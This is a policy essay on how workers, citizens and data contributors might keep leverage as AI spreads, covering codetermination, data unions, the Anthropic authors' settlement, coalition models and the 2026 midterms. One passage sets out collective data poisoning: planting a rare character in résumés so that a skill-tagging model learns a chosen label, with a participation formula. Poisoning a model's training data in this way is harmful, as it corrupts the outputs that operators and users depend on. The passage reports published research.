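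Alaska is also evidence about the shifted-burden argument, because its government depends unusually little on residents' taxes. The fund pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in an ordinary year, and oil supplies much of the rest. Yet the state still has competitive elections and courts that hear challenges to the governor. This counts against a strong version of the argument, in which a state that lives on investments soon stops responding to its citizens. But Alaska, like other oil states, still needs its residents' work. Federal law also protects their rights, and few of them rely on the dividend of $1,000 a year to survive. A country whose citizens lived on the dividend would be taking a much bigger risk.

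The most useful lesson may be legal. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal (the original money saved), but an ordinary law set the dividend formula. Only the principal survived the budget crisis. A country that wanted payments from AI profits to withstand a hostile government could put the formula in its constitution or give people shares they own outright. Either would weaken the state's hold over recipients, but would also make mistakes in the scheme's design harder to correct.

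### What board seats change

Influence could be restored at the level of the state or the company. The best evidence concerns companies, because German law has long given workers a formal role in running them, known as codetermination. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Most companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give workers a third of the seats.

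Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied the effects of such seats in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. Parliament then dropped the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change were otherwise similar, so a lasting difference between them probably came from the worker directors.

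They found no effect on wages, on the gap between higher and lower earners, or on the share of income that went to workers, contrary to the hopes of people who expected board seats to shift income towards workers. Companies with worker directors did not invest less either, and if anything invested more, which undermines the common objection that investors will avoid companies in which workers have power. Results were similar in Finland, which gave employees of larger firms a right to representation in 1991. A study by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that productivity rose slightly but job quality improved very little.

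The most likely explanation is that worker directors hold only a third of the seats. They can ask questions and see plans early, but the shareholders' side can outvote them, and German unions mostly negotiate pay outside the boardroom. Early information could still be valuable with AI, because workers who learn about an automation plan a year ahead have time to bargain over it. The study did not measure decisions about technology, so it can't show whether worker directors change which jobs a company automates.

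### Works councils and AI

German employees have stronger rights through works councils, which the staff of a workplace elect whether or not they belong to a union. Since 2021, employers that plan to use AI have had to inform the council and discuss the plan with it. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

Employers also need the council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This right covers surveillance but not the replacement of workers. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so the court found no monitoring for the council to approve.

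The law treats job losses differently. An employer that plans a major change, such as closing a department, must negotiate with the council, but the council can't make it abandon the change. The council can make it adopt a social plan, which usually means severance pay, because a conciliation board can impose one. So even under one of the world's strongest systems of worker representation, employees replaced by a machine have an enforceable claim to money but only a right to be heard on the decision to replace them.

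Evidence on what councils do with these powers is limited. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) examined a 2016 survey of German employers. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, but councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils favour technology that makes members' jobs easier, although a survey taken at one time can't establish cause. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady (2023) describe how worker representatives at call centres in Germany and Norway used data protection law and their bargaining rights to negotiate limits on monitoring software.

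Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke (2023) report on an OECD survey of about 5,300 finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their work. Good employers may consult more, so the consultation need not be the cause. All this research also predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone. A council's bargaining power rests partly on its members' usefulness to the employer, and nobody has yet studied a council whose employer could do without most of its members.

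These rights are also narrow. Only current employees elect the council, so rejected applicants and customers who deal with the company's software have no vote. Votes over deployment could include them. For instance, a town could hold a ballot on whether its benefits office may use AI to refuse claims. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that restoring influence can also shift the burden elsewhere. If AI shapes what people read and believe, giving voters more power over the state leaves the state more exposed to AI's influence on voters.

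### What the AI companies have proposed

Anthropic (October 2025) and OpenAI (April 2026) have both published papers with ideas for sharing the gains from AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, lists the main ones. The table sorts them by what ordinary people would get.

| Proposal | Company | What people would get | Money or influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week with no loss of pay | OpenAI | The same pay for less work | Money, in effect, plus free time |
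| Public wealth fund, paid for partly by AI companies | OpenAI | A share of investment returns | Money, unless citizens can direct the fund |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Anthropic | A share of investment returns | Money, unless citizens can direct the funds |
| Robot tax | OpenAI | Whatever the government buys with the revenue | Money, which the government controls |
| Compute tax, a charge on the computing that AI uses | Anthropic | Whatever the government buys with the revenue | Money, which the government controls |
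| Automation Adjustment Assistance | Anthropic | Help after losing a job to automation | Money and training |

None of these would by itself let anyone refuse or delay an AI system. The shorter week comes closest to building influence, because it gives people time. Someone who now works 40 hours would get a free day each week, which she could spend at union meetings or with her children, and a 25 per cent rise in hourly pay. That rise would give employers a further reason to automate.

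The taxes raise the problem of the shifted burden because they would make AI a larger source of public revenue. Refusing to tax AI would be no safer, since the companies would keep the money and people would depend on them. Taxes on robots or computing have one advantage over a tax on profits because they make it more expensive to replace a person. If that kept more people in work, the government would need their taxes and labour for longer.

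Anthropic modelled Automation Adjustment Assistance on Trade Adjustment Assistance, so it could have the same political effects. Workers who received help might blame the government less and ask for fewer rules. The programme would also have to certify that AI caused a job loss, which is much harder than certifying a loss from trade when economists can't agree how many jobs AI has taken. People whom employers never hired because of AI would have no layoff to report.

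Free Systems doubts that the public would accept terms drafted by the companies, and expects angry voters to demand much more if unemployment rises. Its examples include requiring workers' consent to automation and banning AI in particular sectors, both forms of influence. This expectation is a forecast, and the essay's own data show state legislators instead proposing modest rules on monitoring and automated decisions.

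A wealth fund could give citizens both money and influence if they decided how it voted its shares. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil income, already votes at thousands of company meetings a year, but its managers decide how to vote. An AI fund could let citizens instruct it on, for example, whether a company should replace its call centres with AI. Most people would probably not take part, because one vote among 250 million would almost never change the result. The fund could instead give the decision to a panel drawn by lot from the public and pay its members for their time, as courts pay jurors.

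## Could people whose data trains AI become an organised interest?

Another proposal would pay people for the data they have already supplied, rather than for being citizens, as a wealth fund would. Companies train AI models on books, photographs, forum posts and conversations with chatbots, and have rarely asked or paid the people who made them. If those people could refuse to supply more, AI companies would have a reason to listen to them. But each person's contribution is tiny, so almost nobody has a reason to fight over it alone.

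### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) proposed treating the data people produce as work for which they can bargain and be paid. Technology companies usually treat data as free raw material, which the team argued gives people little reason to produce good data and distributes the gains unequally. Because a few companies acquire most of the data and benefit from getting it free, the team looked to competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" as a counterweight. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors added that paid data work might provide income and meaning if many traditional occupations disappeared.

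Such a movement would need an organisation that could speak for millions of strangers. In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, Eric Posner and Glen Weyl suggested data unions that could call users out on strike. A platform's users both supply its data and look at its advertisements, so a strike could reduce both its data and its advertising revenue. In Harvard Business Review's *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, Jaron Lanier and Weyl proposed "mediators of individual data", voluntary groups that would negotiate terms for their members' data. A company would have to deal with a mediator whenever it wanted the data, not only during a strike. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes an imaginary law requiring such groups to be democratic. Members could vote on a deal or leave for a rival group, though they might lose access to some online services if they switched.

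Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, apply collective bargaining to AI. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the profit goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Publishing everything openly does not solve this, because the richest companies can gain the most from what is public. Vincent, Prewitt and Li therefore want journalists, researchers and others to pool their information under trusted representatives, who would release it on agreed terms. The terms could include payment, limits on what a company does with its models, and duties to report on them.

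They identify antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices together, as the main obstacle. American law exempts employees' unions from much of this, but it treats freelancers as separate businesses, so a thousand illustrators who agreed on a minimum fee for training data could be breaking the law. They ask regulators to state clearly which joint ventures are legal, and acknowledge that a very large group of contributors could itself become a harmful cartel.

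### A few dollars each

If an AI company shared a tenth of its revenue with the people whose data it uses, each person might receive a few dollars a year. Press reports put OpenAI's yearly revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and near $70 billion in late September. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year. Divided equally among 1.2 billion users, a tenth of that revenue would be about $3.30 each at the lower figure and $5.80 at the higher one.

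Users are only a stand-in for contributors. Many people whose writing trained the models have never opened a chatbot, and some users have contributed almost nothing. Nobody has a list of contributors or an accepted way to value each one's data. An equal split would underpay a prolific scientist and overpay someone who has only asked a chatbot for recipes.

The sum is too small to make people campaign for it. In the earlier $5 billion example, taking part cost $30 of a person's time. Someone who did so for a single payment of $5.83 would lose about $24 even if her effort alone secured it. If the payment came every year forever, it would be worth about $117 today at a 5 per cent discount rate, and she would break even only if she raised the chance of winning by 26 percentage points.

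To pay 1.2 billion people $1,000 a year from a tenth of their revenue, AI companies would need revenue of $12 trillion, more than a third of America's present national output. Supporters of the idea expect AI to become a much larger part of the economy.

The total looks more useful if people don't divide it. A mediator that kept 5 per cent of $7 billion would have $350 million a year to spend on lawyers, auditors and negotiators. The difficulty is persuading people to join before there is any money.

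### The authors' settlement

Authors have done much better than $6. In 2024 Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training its Claude models on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he also found that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

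The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and rights holders have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,100 a book, or $2,900 after the $101.6 million awarded to the lawyers. An author who splits that equally with a publisher would get around $1,450. The first instalment, about 70 per cent of each award, was due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

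A class action solves much of Olson's free-rider problem. The law counts everyone who fits the class definition as a member unless they opt out, so three authors could sue Anthropic on behalf of hundreds of thousands of rights holders. Their lawyers did the organising because they expected a fee. Only about 350 authors opted out, according to L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), some of them hoping to win more in their own lawsuits. By contrast, people would be outside a data union by default and would have to join one at a time.

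Copyright registration also gave the court a list of works and owners, but it excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had copied in the same way. According to the Authors Guild, a book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to precede Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. Fewer than half a million of roughly 7 million files met these conditions. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but many foreign editions and unregistered books did not qualify, nor did writing published only on a blog.

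The authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won money but no say over training. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. None of the reported terms lets authors limit what Claude does. Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. If other courts agree, an author who wants to keep a book out of training would have to stop selling it. But his ruling doesn't bind other courts, and dozens of similar cases are still under way. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 works.

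### Strikes with data

People without registered rights could still try to withhold their data. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated this on a film recommendation system trained on a million ratings from 6,040 people. In a strike, people deleted their ratings but kept using the service, which then showed them films ranked by average rating. In a boycott, they left altogether. The researchers measured how many of the films people liked appeared near the top of their lists.

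With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 per cent of these films. A boycott by 30 per cent of users cut this to 53.9 per cent, while a strike by the same number cut it only to 76.7 per cent. But a list with no personalisation scores only about 1.4 points below the full system, so the strike's 0.7-point drop removed about half of what personalisation added. Netflix has valued personalisation at $1 billion.

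Strikes did less damage to a larger system. With 20 million ratings, a 30 per cent strike removed 37 per cent of the benefit of personalisation, mostly because the strikers' own recommendations got worse. People who had not joined the strike lost 4.2 per cent of the benefit, compared with 25.4 per cent in the smaller system, because the remaining ratings contained most of the same patterns.

Vincent and his co-authors chose 30 per cent as a realistic size for a strike because surveys had found that 28 to 35 per cent of consumers had taken part in boycotts or similar political shopping. But far fewer would join any particular campaign, and Quartz calculated that a 30 per cent strike at Netflix would need about 55 million subscribers. A smaller group with distinctive tastes could do concentrated damage. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the service worsened about seven times as much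 for the other horror fans as for everyone else, though the drop was only 0.24 per cent. This could drive those fans to a competitor, but strikers would also be hurting the people most like themselves.

Protests by users have had mixed results. casilli.fr's *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) reports that Reddit users disrupted the site in 2015 over the dismissal of an employee. In June 2023 thousands of Reddit forums closed to protest new charges for access to the site's data, but the company kept the charges.

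### Changing data instead of withholding it

A much smaller group may succeed if its members coordinate changes to their data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) used almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and a language model that learned to tag each one with skills. Members of the group planted a rare character in their résumés and attached the skill tag they wanted the model to associate with it. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough to make the model apply that tag almost every time the character appeared. If members could change only the text and not the tags, they needed a few hundred.

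Their theory explains why so few people are enough. In a simplified form that assumes a perfectly trained classifier, the share of people who need to take part is at most:

*r* ÷ (1 − *s* + *r*)

Here *s* is the success rate the group wants, and *r* is how often the planted signal already appears in ordinary data. If one résumé in 10,000 contains the character and the group wants to succeed 90 per cent of the time, it needs 0.0001 ÷ 0.1001, or about 0.1 per cent, of the people to take part, which is 30 out of 30,000. The group needs so few members because little other data contradicts what it teaches the model.

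Freelancers could use this power to appear in more searches, but it would not by itself make the platform pay them for their data, and engineers could delete the character if they found it. Groups may also work against each other. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out that real campaigns are usually fragmented and calculate how much influence a group can expect when it knows little about the others' size and plans.

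### Data that companies already have

The film strikers in the simulation could remove their old ratings, and the system then had to learn without them. But an AI company can keep a model it has already trained. *Data Leverage* (2020) therefore concludes that the effect of deleting data depends on rules that force companies to retrain or delete their models. Without such rules, a strike only denies a company new data. That could still matter for news or unpublished specialised work, but it would matter little for novels the company bought and scanned years ago.

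Companies can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models of up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) stayed within 3 per cent of their normal performance when up to 20 per cent of their training data was synthetic. Risks rose substantially at higher proportions. Synthetic data could probably make up for a small strike, but these experiments give less reason to think it could replace most human writing. The models tested were also far smaller than today's largest.

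Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied what happens when a model lacks the examples for one skill. They were interested in developers who remove dangerous material, but a trade that withheld its work would create a similar gap. In their main experiments they trained models to predict chess moves and left out some or all of the training on how to respond to check. The models still learned part of the skill from the rest of the data. For chess, this formula predicted the effect closely:

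odds of a legal reply, compared with a fully trained model = (*f* + *t*) ÷ (1 + *t*)

*f* is the fraction of the skill's examples that remain, and *t* is how much the other data contributes to learning the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. As the models improved, *t* fell from about 0.15 to 0.014. If the same relationship held for a strike, withholding 30 per cent of the examples would leave the improved model with 70 per cent of the normal odds. Withholding all of them would leave it with 1.4 per cent of those odds, compared with 13 per cent for the earlier model.

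A complete strike could therefore hurt a better model more, but a better model also recovers faster. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing examples to their most advanced chess models, the models regained the skill with less than 1 per cent of the training text that a new model needed, or at most 7.5 per cent counting a warm-up period. An AI company might only have to find a few people willing to sell their data. For the strike to work, almost everyone in the trade would have to keep refusing, which is hardest for freelancers who need the money.

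The evidence comes mostly from chess, and the formula worked less well for several other skills. Writing a good novel or diagnosing a patient may depend more on examples that nobody else can supply.

### Licences and union contracts

Some organisations are trying to sell permission before companies take the data. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system that lets a site charge AI companies each time their software collects a page. If a company won't pay, Cloudflare can block its software, provided the software identifies itself. In September internet companies including Reddit and Yahoo backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site publish its terms in a form that software can read. An associated collective plans to negotiate for many publishers at once, as music societies do for songwriters.

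In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM introduced a licence for companies that train AI on its members' songs. Music societies already know who wrote each song and have systems for paying royalties, so they can add AI licences fairly cheaply. They also overcome free riding, because a songwriter has to join to be paid.

Collective licensing works only if companies need permission. An AI company that believes its training is fair use, or that can get the same text from an unprotected copy, has little reason to buy a licence. Large publishers may also negotiate alone, leaving the collective with the members who have the least bargaining power.

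Employers usually own the copyright in what their employees write, so a support agent whose answers train her replacement has nothing to license. But she and her colleagues can bargain with their employer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes contracts won by the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, that protect its members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. The Hollywood writers' 2023 agreement also stops studios from using AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. But even their 2026 contract gives them no veto over AI training on their scripts, whereas studios need actors' consent to copy their voices and faces.

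Spain's Riders Law gives workers' representatives a right to information about the rules behind software that affects jobs and working conditions. This helps them challenge how an employer uses the software, but it doesn't give them a right to withhold the data used to train it.

### Who gets the money and the say

People who own registered works or belong to a union have the best chance of payment, and forum users have neither advantage. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Split equally among the more than 70 million people who used Reddit daily at the time, that would have been less than $1 each per year, but Reddit kept the money.

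| Contributors | Who bargains for them | What they have gained | Say over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of registered books | Lawyers in a class action | About $3,100 a book, before costs | None from the settlement |
| Website publishers | Each publisher, or a new collective | Fees, if AI companies agree to pay | They can try to block collection |
| Union writers and journalists | Their union | Protection for credit, pay or jobs | Some control over AI at work |
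| People who post on forums | Nobody | Nothing directly | Very little |
| Chatbot users | Nobody | Nothing beyond the service | Many can turn off training on their own chats |

Payment gives people a say only if they can refuse to license their work. A songwriter whose collecting society can withhold a licence could ask it to reject companies that make imitations of living artists. An author who has accepted a settlement for past copying can't make a similar demand. Even a society that can refuse may rarely do so, because it earns its income from selling licences and its members would lose royalties.

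Conditions on use could help people who contributed no data. If a large mediator licensed its members' writing only to companies that published independent safety audits, everyone affected by the models would benefit. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want negotiators to be able to set such terms. But a company would probably pay less for a licence with these conditions, so members would give up part of an already small payment for everyone else's benefit. They might agree more readily than dockers or printers would have, since few would miss $6 a year.

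## Does the chance to win general protections shrink as AI advances?

People who supplied training data lose much of their bargaining power once a company has trained its model. Workers may also lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work. The first trades to lose work to AI can still strike effectively, because employers need the people who remain. They often have unions or associations, and the public may sympathise with them while their losses are new. A trade that waits until AI does most of its work could lose these advantages, and would then struggle to win rules that also covered other people.

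Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, quote Justine Bateman, an AI consultant and member of both Hollywood unions, who said during the 2023 strikes, "This is the last time any of these unions will have leverage." She expected that leverage to be gone in three years. The 2026 contracts partly support her prediction, since the writers gained little on AI and the actors got a loosely worded statement about synthetic performers. But studios were also making fewer films and the writers' health plan was losing money, which would have weakened the unions anyway. Authors' position improved over the same period. In 2023 Park and Tegmark could report no successful copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and three years later a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

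### A model of divided opposition

Peter Park and Max Tegmark, of MIT's physics department, built a model to explain why people threatened by AI had not united. In it, a movement that wants AI to assist workers opposes one that wants AI to replace them. The workers' movement has *m* parts, such as separate trades, and its opponent has *n* parts. The opponent has *s* times the total strength of the workers' movement, including money, people and public support.

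Each side's strength is shared equally among its parts, which fight one battle at a time. The movement's chance of winning a battle is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *x*), where *x* = *s* × *m* ÷ *n*

The battles take place along a line. Each win moves the front one place towards the opponent, and each loss moves it one place back. The movement wins the whole conflict if it gets *n* places ahead of where it started, and loses if it falls *m* places behind. Its overall chance of winning is:

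*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) ÷ (1 − *x*^(*m* + *n*))

If *x* is exactly 1, *q* is *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*) instead.

Suppose the opponent has 10 parts and is four times as strong as the movement. A united movement has a 71 per cent chance of winning each battle and a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole conflict. If the movement splits in two, these chances fall to 56 and 39 per cent. If it splits into five, it wins a third of its battles and has about a 0.1 per cent chance of winning the conflict.

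Park and Tegmark keep *s* fixed in each conflict, but AI progress could increase it by making workers easier to replace. The table shows how a larger *s* would affect a movement facing an opponent with 10 parts.

| Opponent's strength (*s*) | Chance of winning if united | Chance if split in two | Gain from uniting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% | −6 points |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | −4 points |
| 4 | 60% | 39% | +21 points |
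| 5 | 50% | 17% | +33 points |
| 8 | 22% | 1% | +21 points |
| 12 | 3% | Almost 0% | +3 points |

Unity slightly hurts the movement when the opponent is weak, because a united movement loses the conflict if it loses its first battle, while a movement with two parts can survive one defeat. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best against a strong enough opponent, but its benefit doesn't keep growing as the opponent gets stronger. By the time the opponent is 12 times as strong, the movement will almost certainly lose whether or not it unites, so uniting helps little.

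### Who agrees to unite

In the model, uniting immediately costs each member *c*, which could be a donation to another trade's strike fund. If the movement wins, each member gains *b* in every later year. People usually value future money less than present money, at a discount rate *r*, so a benefit received *t* years from now is worth *b* × e^(−*rt*) today. The total value today of the benefits from all later years is *b* ÷ (e^*r* − 1).

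A member who refuses to unite can expect that sum multiplied by the divided movement's chance of winning. A member who agrees can expect the sum multiplied by the united movement's chance, minus *c*. She should therefore agree if:

(*q* if united − *q* if divided) × *b* ÷ (e^*r* − 1) > *c*

Suppose illustrators ask an accountant to spend $1,000 on their campaign, and victory would be worth $1,000 a year to her. The opponent is four times as strong, so uniting the two trades raises their chance of winning by 21 percentage points. If *r* is 0.05, she values a dollar next year at 95 cents today and all the future benefits of victory at about $19,500. Supporting the illustrators is then worth about $4,160 to her, so she agrees. If *r* is 0.5, she values next year's dollar at 61 cents and her support is worth only about $330 to her, so she refuses. She would break even at an *r* of about 0.19.

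Park and Tegmark call people with a high *r* "myopic". Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. If the accountant thought the opponent was 12 times as strong, she would value unity at about $600 and give up. If she thought it was only twice as strong, she would see no need to unite. She might also underestimate how much AI will harm her, or expect to benefit when it replaces people. Many digital artists decided in 2022 that the threat from image generators was exaggerated, but the generated pictures improved greatly within a year.

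Park and Tegmark quote statements by technology executives that could encourage each of these beliefs. For example, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Park and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements don't prove that anyone intended to divide the opposition.

### What the model leaves out

The model largely removes the free-rider problem, because the parts unite only if every member agrees. The accountant can veto the alliance, so the whole 21-point gain depends on her. In a real movement, other people could go ahead without her, so even a patient accountant would have a reason to free ride.

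It also has no settlements, so the battles continue until one side wins everything. New York's printers, by contrast, accepted lifetime jobs and stopped fighting. An employer that pays off the strongest trade may divide its opponents more effectively than any misleading statement about AI. Real campaigns also run in several places at once. Oregon's households won their law on electricity prices in 2025, the same year California's unions lost their first bill on automated management.

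The movement's total strength is also fixed, so new losers don't add to it, and winning one battle doesn't improve the odds in the next. Park and Tegmark themselves suggest, though, that the writers' 2023 contract helped the actors win theirs.

Nobody has measured *s*, so the percentages illustrate the argument rather than forecast outcomes. Park and Tegmark support the model with examples such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign and the British defeat of a much larger Italian force in North Africa in 1940 and 1941. They call this evidence preliminary, and it consists of cases in which division did harm the divided side. They also describe how Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity created by the packaging industry, drew attention away from the companies that produced the waste.

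Speed also matters because people may come to depend on AI products, an effect the formula does not include. Park and Tegmark expect AI companies to try to create this dependence before the public organises. Someone who relies on an AI companion or assistant every day may be reluctant to support rules that restrict it, even if she would have supported them a few years earlier.

### Waiting for unemployment

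Andy Hall, the political economist who wrote the Free Systems essay on the AI companies' proposals, expects the strongest public pressure to come later. In May 2026 he saw plenty of anxiety about AI but no backlash, by which he means concrete demands for punitive policies. AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, and state bills on work were modest.

Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He bases this threshold on estimates that a one-point rise in unemployment reduces the vote for the president's party by about one point. Donald Trump would have lost the 2024 election if his vote had been two points lower. Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary" and notes that the estimates come from periods when unemployment usually rose as the economy shrank. The calculation also concerns who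 wins elections, and voters could remove a president over unemployment without demanding anything in particular about AI.

That threshold may also be far off. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute generally expected unemployment of around 5 per cent, and forecast only 6 per cent in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. If it takes a two-point rise in unemployment for most voters to notice, workers in exposed trades could lose much of their leverage before then.

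Hall doesn't think AI companies can solve this by offering generous terms early. He argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with real power, and that the public will see a plan written by the companies as an opening offer. People who have not yet lost their jobs also don't know what they will need. He would rather the companies publish data on how AI affects work and commit to sharing profits if measured unemployment passes a set level.

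An automatic trigger for payments could address the timing problem, because people could bargain for it while employers still needed them and collect after they had lost their leverage. But its value would depend on what it measured, since unemployment figures miss graduates who settle for other work. If the payments also required proof that AI was responsible, the companies would have a strong reason to dispute AI's role.

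### The November 2026 elections

The midterm elections partly tested Hall's prediction, since payroll data still showed total employment growing. In NBC News' exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, and 76 per cent said they would oppose a new one in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that large majorities opposed them. Opposition had risen from 49 per cent in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer, according to PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

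Voters also made concrete demands. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centres, mostly bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning rules. Opponents of data centres won all but one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, or all but two, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on construction. Her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already said the state would stop issuing new permits, but Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some.

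However, only 3 per cent of voters in an October NBC poll chose data centres as the most important issue, according to Reason. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. These findings are compatible with the exit poll, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising also tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart.

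Whether this was the backlash Hall had in mind depends on what angered voters. In May he cited the argument that campaigns against data centres had more to do with local objections to building than with AI. According to Reason magazine, voters' main concern was the price of electricity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told The Hill that data centres also represented people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Adam Kovacevich, of the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting" and called the result a verdict on Trump and the economy.

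The exit poll doesn't settle this. Lau and colleagues describe its question as being about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, so it is unclear how many voters were thinking of AI itself. If a backlash has to be about jobs, Hall's prediction remains untested. But voters did demand punitive rules for part of the AI industry without mass unemployment. They had specific buildings to oppose and, in many places, could vote against them.

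The election results could still help people who don't live near a data centre. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states and won attorney general offices in five, including Texas and Ohio. Many of the party's candidates had also promised to act on digital surveillance. Anger about data centres may have helped elect officials who will write broader rules, though a moratorium on construction would not by itself protect a job applicant from automated screening.

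### Would more losers make a bigger coalition?

More losses could also strengthen a movement by giving it more members. The New Deal began after the Depression had left about a quarter of American workers unemployed. Hall argues that President Roosevelt's advisers designed it under pressure from the populist politician Huey Long, the Townsend movement for old-age pensions, and sit-down strikes, in which workers occupied their factories. The largest sit-down strikes came too late to have caused Congress to create Social Security in 1935, but they preceded the national minimum wage of 1938.

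Sit-down strikers had leverage even though millions of unemployed people wanted their jobs, because staying in the factory kept replacements out and stopped the machines. Office workers replaced by AI would have no equivalent tactic, because the software that does their work might run in another state. Hall also points out that the Depression had hurt the financial elite, whereas an AI boom would enrich the technology's owners. They would have more money to resist new taxes and rules.

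People don't have to lose their own jobs to join a coalition. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that economic fluctuations shift far more votes than the number of people directly affected could explain. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg found that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, which may explain the difference. A plumber whose daughter can't find office work might support rules on AI even if his own business is doing well.

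Workers' power to strike and their power to vote could change differently as AI advances. Suppose that their power to strike for wider protections depends on the share who have lost enough to care, multiplied by the share whose work employers still need. If AI has replaced 10 per cent of workers, the result is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when AI has replaced half of them, then falls back to 0.09 at 90 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of people with a reason to vote for protections would keep growing, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. A movement that formed late would have to rely on elections, so it would need governments that still responded to them.

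People who lose out to AI may not unite politically, even as their number grows. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI job losses and Republicans to emphasise new manual jobs, such as building data centres. Office workers in cities are more exposed to AI and more likely to vote Democratic, so Republican politicians could treat their losses as other people's problem. Leicht therefore thinks it would be a mistake to count on job losses to produce support for strong regulation.

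Data centres followed a different course because Abbott and other Republicans abandoned their earlier support. But Leicht also expected voters to distrust a party that turned against a development it had overseen, and Abbott lost. Factories, farms, data centres and electricity bills are spread across both parties' territory. Office job losses may remain a more partisan issue unless they spread well beyond the cities.

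### Trades that disappear before they organise

The New Republic argues that AI may eliminate jobs before the people who hold them see themselves as a group with common interests. Steelworkers shared a workplace, a craft and an employer. Programmers and analysts often see themselves as individual professionals, and tend to recognise that they are workers only after losing their jobs. One software engineer, who now instructs AI systems instead of writing code, seemed proud to call himself an "AI manager". If he thinks he has been promoted, he is unlikely to join a union to resist the change.

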